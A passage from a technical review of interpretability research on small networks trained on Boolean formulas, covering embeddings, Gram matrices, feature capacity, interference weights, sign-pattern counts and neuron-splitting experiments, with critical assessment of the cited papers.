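The researcher must also know C0, because W1 alone does not show whether the network has an embedding. In a network without one, a neuron with the row (0, 0, 2, 0) does respond to x3 alone. The method also works with a learned embedding if the researcher can read its weights. Kong and colleagues put a trainable embedding in front of some of their networks, and the product of the two matrices still gives the exact weights on the variables.

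### Trained networks with an embedding

Adler and colleagues trained three networks on an OR of eight separate pairs. One had no embedding (C0 was the identity matrix), one had a Hadamard embedding, and one had a symmetric random embedding. W1 looked random in the two networks with embeddings, but the product W1C0 showed the familiar structure in both, with partners having matching positive weights on positive witnesses and opposite signs on negative ones. The network with the Hadamard embedding had fewer positive witnesses than the network without an embedding, but its codes looked similar.

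In the Hadamard network, the largest raw weights of neuron 3 were in columns 2 and 15, but the product showed that the neuron belonged to the codes of two clauses, (x0 AND x9) and probably (x3 AND x12). The paper gives the second clause as (x2 AND x12), which does not occur in the formula. Adler and colleagues conclude that anyone deciding which weights to prune should look at them in the feature basis.

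W1C0 is algebraically guaranteed to describe the network correctly, so the experiment tests whether training still finds codes when an embedding comes first. It is not surprising that it does with the Hadamard matrix. Each step of plain gradient descent changes W1C0 by the step a network without an embedding would take, multiplied by C0ᵀC0. For a Hadamard matrix, C0ᵀC0 is a multiple of the identity, so the embedding changes only the size of the steps. A random embedding also changes their direction, so the codes in that network are stronger evidence that training finds codes despite an embedding. All three embeddings were square, with 16 coordinates for 16 variables, so none had to compress the features.

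### Deeper layers

A second hidden layer receives the outputs of the first, which mix the features that the first layer computed. Adler and colleagues propose treating every weight matrix as a product, W = CD. D unmixes the old features by turning the neurons' outputs into one number per feature. C then encodes the new features by giving matching weights to the old features that each new one combines. If 100 neurons carry 300 features to another 100 neurons, D is 300 by 100 and C is 100 by 300, but the network contains only their 100 by 100 product.

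Adler and Shavit's hand-built network has this form by design, because they multiply the matrices of neighboring steps in advance. Adler and colleagues hypothesize that trained matrices also have this form, and they want to recover the factors. In the first layer, D has to undo the embedding, so DC0 is close to the identity and W1C0 = CDC0 is close to C.

The factorization W = CD is one of infinitely many, because CD equals (CA)(A⁻¹D) for any invertible matrix A of the right size. For example, the row (0, 0, 2, 0) is both (1, 1, −1, −1) times the Hadamard embedding and (0, 0, 2, 0) times the identity.

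A researcher can narrow the choice further by requiring that C contain recognizable codes and that D work as a readout with small errors, like those in the constructions of Hänni and colleagues. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a toy model whose output matrix is almost exactly a scaled approximate inverse of its input matrix, so trained networks can contain a matrix much like D. But checking the accuracy of a candidate D requires already knowing the features.

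Adler and colleagues outline a method for working through a network layer by layer, which they call *cascading feature disentanglement*:

1. Multiply W1 by C0 to get the first coding matrix, C1.
2. Use C1 to work out which features the first layer computes, and which pattern of neuron outputs represents each one.
3. Make these patterns the columns of a matrix D2*, which serves as an approximate inverse of D2.
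4. Multiply W2 by D2* to estimate C2, and continue with the next layer.

They acknowledge that they have no algorithm for the second step. They compare themselves to Diffie and Hellman, who proposed public-key cryptography before the RSA algorithm existed to implement it. The comparison shows that an outline can be worth publishing, but it is not evidence that this one will work.

The ReLU makes the second step hard because one feature can produce several patterns of neuron outputs. In the three-neuron network, the outputs are (1, 0, 1) when x1 and x2 are on. If x3 is also on, they are (1, 0, 2), even though the same clause is true. The output weights are all 1, so the clause seems to contribute 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. No single column of D2* can match both patterns. An average pattern may be good enough when few inputs are on, but each layer's estimate depends on the previous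 layer's, so errors could build up.

Adler and colleagues also suggest training a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activity and using the directions it learns as D2*. A researcher could then study any layer without decoding the earlier ones, but would need data on the layer's activity as well as the trained weights.

### The Gram matrix

The *Gram matrix* W1ᵀW1 summarizes which columns resemble each other. Its entry for two variables is the dot product of their columns, found by multiplying the two weights on each neuron and adding the results. For the three-neuron network without an embedding, it is:

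| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| x4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The two blocks of 2s match the two clauses, and the 1s come from the shared neuron. If the network has an embedding, the researcher should use W1C0 in place of W1, because the blocks in W1 would group embedding coordinates instead of variables.

Kong and colleagues trained a network with eight neurons on eight separate clauses of four variables. Its Gram matrix showed clear codes for four of the clauses and blurred codes for the other four. The network's accuracy was 78.7 percent.

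Unlike the pairing method in the section on reading the hidden layer, the Gram matrix can also reveal groups of four. Kong and colleagues find these groups automatically with k-means, an algorithm that sorts items into a chosen number of clusters. They score the clusters by the share of variable pairs correctly put together or kept apart, and by the adjusted Rand index. The first score is high even for bad clusters, because only 48 of the 496 pairs of 32 variables belong together. A random division into eight groups of four would score about 83 percent. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this. It averages 0 for random groups and is 1 for perfect ones.

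Negative witnesses can hide a block, just as they can hide the correlation between partners in the pairing method. In the invented five-neuron example used to explain that method, the dot product of x3 and x11 is only 0.43, while each column's dot product with itself is 3.03. Using only the rows of positive witnesses makes the block visible again.

### Feature capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, reduce each row of the Gram matrix to one number, the *capacity* of a feature. If wᵢ is the column of feature i, then

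capacity of i = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all the features, including i itself. Capacity is the fraction of a dimension that the network devotes to the feature. It lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities of all the features cannot add up to more than the number of neurons. The table shows three cases with two features and two neurons:

| First column | Second column | Dot product | Capacity of each | Total |
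|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1/(1 + 0.36) = 0.74 | 1.47 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 | 1 |

In the task that Scherlis and colleagues studied, the correct output is a weighted sum of the squares of the features. The features never have to interact, so any overlap between their columns is harmful. They found that the best network gives each of the most important features its own dimension and ignores the least important ones. It lets the features in between share dimensions if the inputs are sparse enough.

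In a network trained on a formula, however, the variables in a clause should overlap. If four variables have identical columns that are orthogonal to all the others, each has a capacity of 0.25, and the clause has a total capacity of 1. When the codes for different clauses are perfectly separate, the total capacity of all variables therefore equals the number of clauses rather than the number of variables.

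Kong and colleagues describe the measure as the capacity of each clause, but they apply the formula to the columns of W1, which belong to variables. To measure clauses, a researcher could replace each column with the list of neuron outputs when only that clause is true. The two methods give different results in the hand-built network with three clauses, where (x2 AND x4) and (x7 AND x9) each have a code of two neurons and share one of them. The column for x2 has a dot product of 2 with itself and with the column for x4, and of 1 with the columns for x7 and x9, so its capacity is 4/(4 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 0.4. The capacity of the clause (x2 AND x4) is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

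Kong and colleagues treat a higher total as a sign of less superposition. This is reasonable for networks trained on the same formula, which they compare after splitting neurons, but not across formulas of different sizes. The next table compares their results for ordinary eight-neuron networks with two reference values. The values for random columns are estimates for columns of equal length.

| Clauses of four | Perfectly separate codes | Random columns | Trained network |
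|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | about 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 8 | about 6.8 | 3.9 |
| 32 | Not possible | about 7.7 | 7.7 |

The total rises with the number of clauses simply because more columns fill the eight dimensions. With 32 clauses, it is the same as for random columns. With 3 or 8 clauses, random columns have a higher total than trained ones, so a high total is not evidence of codes. The trained networks' totals are also lower than those for separate codes, so the columns of different clauses must overlap.

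Rotating the weight matrix changes neither the capacities, as Scherlis and colleagues note, nor the Gram matrix. But a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation usually changes what the network computes. A researcher still needs the signs and biases of the individual neurons to establish that they compute ANDs.

### A learned dictionary in place of the embedding

The matrix that mixes a language model's features is unknown, but the directions a sparse autoencoder learns provide an estimate of it. These are directions in the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that the model's layers read and update. Together they form a dictionary that can replace C0. Multiplying a later weight matrix by the dictionary gives a weight for each feature. Researchers call the resulting weights between features *virtual weights* because the model does not store them individually.

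Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, computed such products for sparse autoencoders trained on two Gemma-2 models and on Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated which input tokens activate each feature and which output tokens it makes more likely. One Gemma feature, for example, makes tokens such as "freezer", "refrigeration" and "chilled" more likely. They also multiplied the feature directions by the weights of the next attention layer, which determine how strongly each position in a text draws on the others. This product is the closest counterpart to W1C0.

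About a quarter of the features in the Gemma models promoted a coherent group of output tokens, though that share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng set after inspecting examples. They then tested the predictions by switching features off. Switching off a feature with a coherent group changed the score of its top token more than switching off a similar feature without one, in 88 to 100 percent of pairs depending on the test. Features that the weights linked to attention also affected it much more than comparison features did. Liu and Deng tested each feature on the text that activated it most, so the results show that the predicted effects are real but not how much they matter in ordinary text.

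This calculation is less exact than W1C0 in a toy network because the dictionary is only an estimate and does not capture all of the model's activity. The models also rescale the residual stream before each layer by an amount that depends on everything in it, whereas Liu and Deng rescale each feature's direction separately.

A basis can also come from methods other than a sparse autoencoder. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits a neuron's weights into directions associated with groups of words. In its tests, these directions better explained what activates a neuron than sparse autoencoder features did.

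### Interference weights

Even a perfect dictionary would leave a problem, because language models have far more features than the residual stream has dimensions. A small example is three features in two dimensions, whose unit-length directions are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. Suppose a neuron should compute x1 AND x2 using feature weights of (1, 1, 0). The obvious row for W1 is the sum of the first two directions, but multiplying it by C0 gives feature weights of (½, ½, −1) instead.

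No other row can produce (1, 1, 0) either, because the three directions add up to zero and so the three weights always do too. With a threshold of 0.75, the neuron computes x1 AND x2 correctly as long as x3 is off. If all three features are on, its weighted sum is 0 and it fails to detect that the clause is true. This rarely matters if the features are sparse, but the weights are misleading to read because the one largest in magnitude belongs to a feature that is not in the clause.

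Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these *interference weights* in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic. They consider two definitions. The first compares each weight with the value it would ideally have if the network did not need superposition. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it lowers the error or leaves it unchanged.

They illustrate the problem with a network that compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructs them. Its virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW, which is also the formula for the Gram matrix. Each feature should affect only itself in this task, so the diagonal entries are real and the others are interference. In a network trained on a formula, however, the off-diagonal entries reveal the clauses.

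When Olah and colleagues trained a second network from a different random start, the real weights were large and positive in both networks, while the interference weights were unrelated across the two. A researcher could apply the same check here by comparing the Gram matrices of two networks trained on the same formula. In a more complicated toy model, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so a size threshold could not separate them.

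Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found such weights in a one-layer model trained on ordinary text. The model had 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 numbers. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" was to the output token "utions", making "utions" more likely to be predicted after "IN". In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so the weight could only make predictions worse. A faulty choice of features cannot explain this weight, because it was calculated without a dictionary, from two matrices the researchers knew exactly.

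Turner and colleagues expressed the whole model as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. They measured how much each weight affected the model's predictions, and tested samples of the weights to see whether removing each one increased the error. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at all sizes. The largest weights were the important ones for some features but were interference for others.

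Removing the 70 percent of weights with the least effect raised the error by only 0.01, compared with a final training error of about 3.3. Removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07 and still left about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, 48 percent of the weights were helpful on average, so filtering out interference would not by itself make the model easy to read. Turner and colleagues suspect that making it easy to read would require a better basis than tokens and learned features.

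Other studies also needed more than the weights. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that connections inferred from weights alone are especially noisy in the middle layers of language models, and adds a validation step to remove the spurious ones. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns a ranking of virtual weights. In a toy model of the kind Olah and colleagues built, keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower error than keeping all of them.

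Networks trained on formulas could provide a stricter test of such filters, because the formula determines which variables belong together. The test would need an embedding with fewer coordinates than variables, for example 8 coordinates for 16 variables. Adler and colleagues used square embeddings, which have as many coordinates as variables, so W1C0 need not contain any interference weights.

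## Counting codes and predicting when the network fails

A researcher can read a network with eight pairs by eye, but comparing many networks requires a number for each. Adler and colleagues counted how often certain patterns of signs occur on each clause, then compared the counts with the networks' errors. They used the random-clause recipe with 32 variables, 2 to 64 clauses of four variables each, and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons. Most of the counts use the signs of W1C0, in which each column belongs to one variable.

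### Counting sign patterns

Each neuron has a sign pattern on a clause's four variables, such as 4P or 3P1N. Counting the neurons with each pattern on each clause, then averaging over the clauses, gives one number per pattern for the whole network. The most important number is the count of 4P among positive witnesses, because those neurons make up a clause's code.

Some patterns occur by chance, so Adler and colleagues also counted them in networks with random weights. The table shows what to expect if coin flips decide the signs. The last column is for 32 neurons, the number of positive witnesses in a 64-neuron layer if they make up half of it.

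| Pattern | Chance per neuron | Expected number per clause |
|---|---|---|
| 4P | 1/16 | 2 |
| 3P1N | 4/16 | 8 |
| 2P2N | 6/16 | 12 |
| 3N1P | 4/16 | 8 |
| 4N | 1/16 | 2 |

This baseline is too low if training makes most of a neuron's weights positive. A neuron with 70 percent positive weights has positive weights on all four variables in about 24 percent of four-variable sets, whether or not those variables form a clause. A stricter control is to shuffle the weights within each trained neuron and count again. Shuffling keeps the share of positive weights but breaks any link with the clauses.

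### The decline of 4P

Adler and colleagues found an average of about 14 occurrences of 4P per clause in networks with 64 neurons and 4 clauses, seven times the 2 expected by chance. The average fell as they added clauses. The networks began to make errors when it dropped below about 1.5 to 2, which happened at roughly one clause per neuron.

Some clauses can have no code even when the average is 2 per clause. If the patterns were scattered over the clauses at random, about 14 percent of clauses would have none at an average of 2, and 22 percent at an average of 1.5. At an average of 14, fewer than one clause in a million would have none. Training may spread the patterns more evenly than that, but the calculation suggests why errors could begin while clauses still have at least one code on average.

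A clause without a 4P neuron isn't necessarily lost, however. The sum

ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x3 + x4 − 1)

is 2 when all four variables are on and at most 1 otherwise. Two neurons can therefore compute the clause together, although neither has positive weights on all four variables. A count of 4P would miss this solution.

An average of 2 also doesn't guarantee that the network works. An untrained layer of 64 neurons with random signs has that average whatever the formula. For 16 neurons the chance value is 0.5, so an average of 2 is four times chance. The same threshold therefore means different things at different widths. In the widest network, the count at the point of failure is about what chance would give.

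The decline of 4P and the rise in error also share a cause, the growing number of clauses. Adding clauses leaves fewer neurons for each and gives the network more near misses to reject, so both quantities would change together even if the network relied on some other mechanism. Comparing networks with the same numbers of neurons and clauses would remove this common cause. Adler and colleagues trained on ten random formulas per setting, so one could check whether the formulas with more 4P patterns also have lower error. Comparing clauses with and without codes inside a single network would be a stricter test.

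### What the negative witnesses detect

Every False example in this recipe is a near miss. A 4P neuron with a low threshold still responds to such an input, but more weakly than to a true clause. Negative witnesses can supply the missing evidence for False. Adler and colleagues found that the main pattern among these witnesses is 3N1P, followed by 2P2N.

For example, a negative witness could have weights of −1 on x1, x2 and x3, a weight of +2 on x4, and a bias of +1. The first three variables have equal weights, so eight rows cover all sixteen inputs.

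| Number of x1, x2, x3 on | x4 | Sum with bias | Output | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | 1 | 1 | False |
| 1 | off | 0 | 0 | False |
| 2 | off | −1 | 0 | False |
| 3 | off | −2 | 0 | False (near miss) |
| 0 | on | 3 | 3 | False |
| 1 | on | 2 | 2 | False |
| 2 | on | 1 | 1 | False (near miss) |
| 3 | on | 0 | 0 | True |

The neuron is inactive when the clause is true, so it doesn't push the output away from the correct answer. It activates whenever x4 is on and the clause is false, which covers three of the four near misses. A second neuron with its positive weight on x1 would activate on the remaining one, where x4 is off, so two such neurons are enough to detect all four.

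The signs of a neuron's weights determine which near misses it can detect. Switching off a variable raises the sum if its weight is negative and lowers it if its weight is positive. So if the sum is exactly zero when the clause is true, the neuron responds to one near miss for each negative weight: three for 3N1P, two for 2P2N and one for 3P1N.

A 4N neuron would be best by that rule, since it could detect all four near misses. But with four weights of −1, it needs a bias above 3 to respond to them, so its output exceeds 3 whenever all four variables are off. If five of 32 variables are on at random, that happens for 49 percent of inputs, including many in which another clause is true. A 3N1P neuron avoids this problem. With weights of −1, −1, −1 and +3 and no bias, it outputs zero both when the clause is true and when all its variables are off, and it still detects three near misses. This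 is a plausible reason for training to favor 3N1P, but the arithmetic is not evidence about how training proceeds.

It is informative that 3N1P is more common than 2P2N, because chance would favor 2P2N if positive and negative weights were equally likely: 2P2N has six possible arrangements and 3N1P only four. But here too the baseline depends on the share of positive weights. If only a quarter of a neuron's weights were positive, chance would make 3N1P twice as common as 2P2N. The shuffling control would distinguish a general excess of negative weights from a pattern tied to the clauses.

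Readers of the original paper should know that its text sometimes swaps the names 3N1P and 3P1N.

### The packing estimate

Adler and colleagues explain the decline of 4P by counting the space available for codes. For j neurons, l inputs and k clauses, the argument has four steps:

1. About half the neurons are positive witnesses, which gives j/2.
2. Each has positive weights on about half the inputs, which gives l/2.
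3. A 4P pattern takes up four positive weights, so each of these neurons has room for l/8 clauses.
4. Together they have room for j/2 × l/8 = jl/16 patterns, or jl/(16k) per clause.

With 16 neurons, 32 inputs and 16 clauses, there are 8 positive witnesses with 16 positive weights each. Each witness has room for four clauses, so there are 32 patterns in total, or 2 per clause.

The first two steps are observations about trained networks rather than derived results. If a fraction w of the neurons are positive witnesses and a fraction q of their weights are positive, the same steps give wqjl/(4k). Neither fraction has to be one half. Adler and colleagues found that w rises with the share of True examples in the training set. If w rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the estimate would be 1.8 times as high. An experiment could test whether such a network can also handle 1.8 times as many clauses before failing.

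The fraction q matters even more. If every weight of every positive witness were positive, each clause would have j/2 occurrences of 4P, the most possible. But all these neurons would respond to any four variables, so their responses would not distinguish one clause from another. A useful neuron therefore needs some weights that are not positive. The packing argument doesn't explain why a network settles on a q of about one half, because that would require an account of interference.

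Several results from Adler and colleagues provide a check on the estimate. For two-variable clauses, each pattern uses two positive weights, so the estimate becomes jl/(8k).

| Network | Estimate | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 64 neurons, 32 inputs, 4 clauses of four | 32 | About 14 |
| 16 neurons, 16 inputs, 8 pairs | 4 | 5 on average, in the three codes given earlier |
| 128 neurons, 128 inputs, 125 runs of four | 8.2 | 12.77 |
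| First errors, at one clause per neuron | 2 | 1.5 to 2 |

The estimate is far too high for four clauses, probably because most of the inputs don't affect the formula's value. Four random clauses contain only about 13 of the 32 variables, and positive weights on the other 19 can't contribute to a code. Setting l to 13 instead of 32 lowers the estimate from 32 to 13, close to the observed 14. This correction is inferred from a single point on the curve. It makes little difference from about 16 clauses onward, because by then the formula contains nearly all the variables.

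The runs of four have the opposite problem. Their codes are longer than the estimate if they contain only positive witnesses. The third step of the argument assumes that each positive weight serves one clause, but neighboring runs share three variables, so one positive weight can serve several. For example, there are five ways to choose four variables from five, and a neuron with positive weights on all five variables has 4P on each of these five clauses. Under the third step's assumption, it could serve only 1.25 clauses.

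The estimate is therefore not a maximum. Random signs make the same point. They produce about j/32 occurrences of 4P per clause on positive witnesses, regardless of k. For 32 inputs the estimate is 2j/k, which falls to j/32 at 64 clauses and below it for larger formulas:

| Neurons | Random signs | Estimate, 16 clauses | Estimate, 32 clauses | Estimate, 64 clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
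| 32 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 64 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The largest formula that Adler and colleagues used in these experiments has 64 clauses. At that size, the estimated number of 4P patterns equals the number expected by chance, so finding that many would not by itself be evidence of codes. (If exactly 16 of each neuron's 32 weights are positive, the number expected by chance is slightly lower, and the two values are equal at 79 clauses.) The estimate is more informative for small networks with moderate numbers of clauses, where it is well above the number expected by chance.

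### Neurons or weights

"One clause per neuron" may be an accident of using 32 inputs. If errors begin when the estimate falls to 2, the limit on the number of clauses is

k = jl/32

This equals j only when l is 32. With 16 neurons and 64 inputs, the limit would be 32 clauses, or two per neuron. With 16 neurons and 16 inputs, it would be 8. Since j × l is the number of first-layer weights in a network without an embedding, the rule might generalize to one clause per 32 weights. Adler and Shavit's theoretical bound also ties the number of features to the number of parameters. But all these experiments used 32 inputs, so they don't show whether the number of neurons or the number of weights sets the limit.

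The read-once formulas of Kong and colleagues come closer to a test, because each clause adds four new inputs. With l = 4k, the estimate becomes j/4 regardless of the number of clauses, so for 8 neurons it stays at 2. If the limit were one clause per neuron, performance would instead deteriorate sharply beyond 8 clauses.

Kong and colleagues report the accuracy of ordinary networks with 8 neurons and a learned embedding:

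| Clauses | Inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 86.8% |
| 8 | 32 | 80.6% |
| 16 | 64 | 79.2% |
| 32 | 128 | 76.6% |

Accuracy falls by only 4 points between 8 and 32 clauses, as one would expect if weights mattered more than neurons. But a network can score 75 percent on this recipe while getting every near miss wrong, so accuracy may have had little room to fall. A better experiment would start with networks that make almost no errors, keep the sparse inputs of the random-clause recipe, and vary only the number of variables.

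### Error and width

In another experiment, Adler and colleagues fixed the formula at 64 clauses and varied the number of hidden neurons. The error fell as the layer widened. They relate this trend to the *scaling laws* of large models, the regular relationships between a model's size and its loss. They say their approach exactly quantifies and explains how the number of parameters determines what a network can compute.

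With 64 clauses and 32 inputs, the packing estimate equals j/32, where j is the number of neurons. It reaches 1.5 at 48 neurons and 2 at 64, so errors should become rare in that range. The estimate doesn't predict how large the error will be in narrower networks. That would require an estimate of how often a clause with one code neuron, or none, leads to a wrong answer.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, offer two other explanations of why loss falls with width, using a toy model that stores and reconstructs features. In one regime, the network represents the most frequent features well, and the loss comes from the rest, which it ignores. In the other, it represents all the features with overlapping directions, and the loss comes mainly from the overlaps. As Shi and colleagues summarize the argument for the second regime, the squared overlap between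 two such directions averages 1/m in a space of m dimensions, so the loss also falls as 1/m.

The two explanations suggest different curves of error against width for a formula whose clauses are equally common. Suppose a network needs one neuron for each clause it computes and ignores the rest. With 64 clauses, it would compute a quarter of them with 16 neurons, half with 32 and all with 64. On balanced data, the error would fall in a straight line, from about 37.5 percent to 25 percent to zero. If every clause had a code and the errors came from overlap, the error would fall more gradually and would not reach zero at any particular width.

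Kong and colleagues' networks with 8 clauses and 32 inputs fit the gradual decline better. The table shows their error next to the packing estimate, which is j/4 here.

| Neurons | Estimated 4P per clause | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 29.7% |
| 8 | 2 | 19.8% |
| 16 | 4 | 12.9% |
| 32 | 8 | 8.4% |

Each doubling of the width removes about a third of the error. This trend continues through 8 neurons, where there is one clause per neuron and the estimate is 2. Even at an estimate of 8, the network gets one input in twelve wrong. A threshold of 1.5 to 2 therefore doesn't hold in general. Kong and colleagues switch on 8 to 12 of the 32 variables in their True examples, compared with 4 to 6 in the experiments by Adler and colleagues, and more active variables cause more interference. Kong and colleagues also trained these networks for only 50 passes over the data, with a learned embedding and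 random variation in the inputs, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference matters.

The resemblance to large models is looser still. Liu, Liu and Gore compared their prediction with openly available language models and, as Shi and colleagues report, found that the loss is inversely proportional to width raised to the power of 0.91, close to the predicted power of 1. That comparison treats each token as a feature and examines only the output layer. Shi and colleagues argue that such a match is a reason to test whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the frequency of the features changes. The same applies to codes. Two curves can slope downward for different reasons, and the error in the formula task is the share of wrong yes/no answers, whereas the toy model of Liu, Liu and Gore measures reconstruction error.

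### When the patterns appear in training

Adler and colleagues also tracked the patterns during training. The number of 4P patterns settles by the second pass over the data, while the error is still about 55 percent. The 3N1P patterns develop later.

The labels are balanced, so a network that always answered True would be wrong half the time. This network is wrong 55 percent of the time, even though its 4P patterns are already in place. Kong and colleagues say earlier work showed that the emergence of codes is "tightly correlated" with better performance, but their definition of a code also requires a negative bias and a positive output weight. The timing here shows that the 4P sign pattern alone can appear well before the network answers accurately.

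The 3N1P patterns may bring the error down, since they appear at the right time and can detect the near misses on which a network with only soft ANDs would fail. But training may also change the network after the second pass in ways that reduce the error without affecting the count of 4P. For example, a neuron with weights of 1 on all four variables and a bias of −1 outputs 3 for a true clause and 2 for a near miss. If training lowers the bias to −3, the outputs become 1 and 0, so the neuron separates the two cases perfectly with the same sign pattern.

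The early appearance of 4P also doesn't show where the codes come from. A layer of 64 neurons starts with about two 4P patterns per clause by chance, and training could strengthen those or build new ones on other neurons. The average count doesn't show which happens, but listing the neurons that have the pattern at the start and after two passes could. Shi and colleagues also regard the conditions under which training produces such patterns as unresolved.

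An experiment could separate the effect of the later sign patterns from the effect of the weights' sizes and the biases. After the second pass, the researcher would fix the sign of every weight and train only the sizes and the biases. If the error still fell to its usual level, the network would not need the 3N1P patterns that normally form later. If the error stayed high, some of the later sign changes would be necessary, and the researcher could then let only the negative witnesses' signs change to test whether those changes are the necessary ones.

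## Testing the explanation by splitting neurons

The counts of sign patterns in the previous section fall as errors rise, but that does not show that sharing neurons causes the errors. A more direct test is to reduce the sharing and see whether accuracy improves. Adding neurons to an ordinary layer also adds weights, so any improvement could come from the extra weights. Kong and colleagues therefore widened trained networks while holding the number of non-zero weights constant, a procedure they call *Fixed Parameter Expansion*.

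### How to split a neuron

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network, here called *dense* because every neuron has a weight from every input.
2. Replace each hidden neuron with α copies that have the same bias and output weight.
3. Divide the inputs among the copies. Each copy keeps the weights of its own inputs and has zeros for the rest.
4. Remove the smallest weights in both layers until the number of non-zero weights is back to what it was. This step is necessary because the copies have brought in extra output weights.
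5. Continue training, with the zeros fixed.

With 32 inputs, 8 neurons, one output and α = 2, the first layer has 256 non-zero weights before and after step 3. The number of output weights increases from 8 to 16, so step 4 removes 8 of the 272 weights. The formula for step 4 counts only weights, so the network keeps its eight additional biases, which give it 16 adjustable thresholds instead of 8.

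The researcher can divide the inputs at random or by clause, so that all the variables of a clause go to the same copy. The three-neuron network from the first section shows the difference. Its third neuron, ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 1), serves both clauses of (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4). The table gives the neuron's output and the combined output of its two copies before further training.

| Inputs that are on | Original neuron | Copies see x1, x2 and x3, x4 | Copies see x1, x3 and x2, x4 |
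|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x3, x4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x1, x3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Splitting by clause turns the polysemantic neuron into two exact ANDs and removes the false signal for x1 and x3. The other split produces two ANDs that are not in the formula.

Further training cannot always repair a bad split. If every neuron received only x1 and x3 or only x2 and x4, the output would be the sum of one function of x1 and x3 and another of x2 and x4. The total for {x1, x2} plus the total for {x3, x4} would then equal the total for {x1, x4} plus the total for {x2, x3}. The first two totals must be positive and the last two must not be, so no choice of weights would work. A random split divides the inputs separately for each original neuron, so this failure is unlikely in a larger layer.

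### Eight clauses and eight neurons

In their main case study, Kong and colleagues used the read-once recipe with eight clauses of four variables. They trained a dense network with eight neurons for 1,000 passes over the data, split each neuron into two, and trained for another 1,000 passes. A quarter of the examples in this recipe are near misses. The last column below shows each network's error rate on near misses, assuming it made no other errors.

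| Network | Accuracy | Implied error on near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 78.7% | 85% |
| Random split | 88.7% | 45% |
| Clause split | 99.4% | 2% |

The clause split increased the number of clauses with a clear code from four to all eight. After the random split, many codes were broken up between copies.

Both split networks have 16 neurons and the same number of non-zero weights, so neither width nor sparsity can explain the 10.7-point difference between them. That difference must come from which variables share a neuron. The 10-point difference between the dense network and the random split is harder to interpret, because splitting changes several things at once.

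Kong and colleagues attribute much of the dense network's poor performance to neurons having to represent several overlapping features. But eight neurons are enough for eight clauses. Each neuron can have weights of 1 on the variables of one clause, zeros elsewhere, and a bias of −11.5, which separates true clauses from near misses in this recipe. With output weights of 1 and an output bias of −0.25, the network makes no errors and uses only 32 of its 256 first-layer weights. The dense network can therefore represent a solution, but training did not find it.

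### Coverage and collisions

Kong and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for random splits. They compare a dense layer of r neurons with a layer of αr neurons, each connected to a random fraction 1/α of the variables. The formula has C clauses of k variables.

The first part concerns *coverage*. A neuron covers a clause if it receives all k variables.

1. A neuron receives any given variable with probability 1/α, so it covers a given clause with probability of about α^(−k).
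2. All αr neurons miss the clause with probability (1 − α^(−k))^(αr), which is about e^(−r/α^(k−1)).
3. The chance that the layer misses at least one of the C clauses is at most C times as large.
4. This is below a chosen tolerance ε if r > α^(k−1) ln(C/ε).

The second part concerns *collisions*, which Kong and colleagues count once for every neuron that covers both clauses of a pair. In the dense layer, every neuron covers every pair. In the sparse layer, a neuron covers a pair only if it receives all 2k variables, which happens with probability of about α^(−2k). The sparse layer has α times as many neurons, so the number of collisions falls by a factor of about α^(2k−1). They treat collisions as a proxy for how hard the network is to train, since a neuron that covers two clauses receives conflicting updates from them.

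For the case study, α = 2, k = 4 and C = 8. To cover all the clauses with 95 percent probability, the original layer would need 8 × ln(160), or about 41 neurons. (The approximation in step 1 gives a slightly low figure for 32 variables, and the exact probability gives 49.) The experiment used eight neurons, for which the upper bound on the chance of missing a clause is 8/e, or about 2.9. This bound is uninformative because it is above 1. With α = 4, the layer would need about 325 neurons.

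Randomly splitting eight neurons leaves many clauses uncovered. If each copy gets 16 of the 32 variables, a clause's four variables end up in the same copy about 10 percent of the time. For a given clause, the chance that this happens for none of the eight original neurons is about 43 percent, so on average 3.4 of the eight clauses have no neuron that receives all four of their variables.

The next table applies the definitions to all three networks, assuming the clause split gives each copy four clauses. The values for the random split are exact averages for 32 variables.

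| | Dense | Random split | Clause split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables each neuron sees | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Cases of a neuron covering a clause | 64 | 6.5 | 64 |
| Collisions | 224 | 0.5 | 96 |
| Accuracy | 78.7% | 88.7% | 99.4% |

The clause split has nearly 200 times as many collisions as the random split but makes far fewer errors, evidently because it keeps every clause intact. The random split has almost no collisions, mainly because its neurons cover so few complete clauses, and a collision requires at least two in the same neuron.

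### What the gain from random splits rests on

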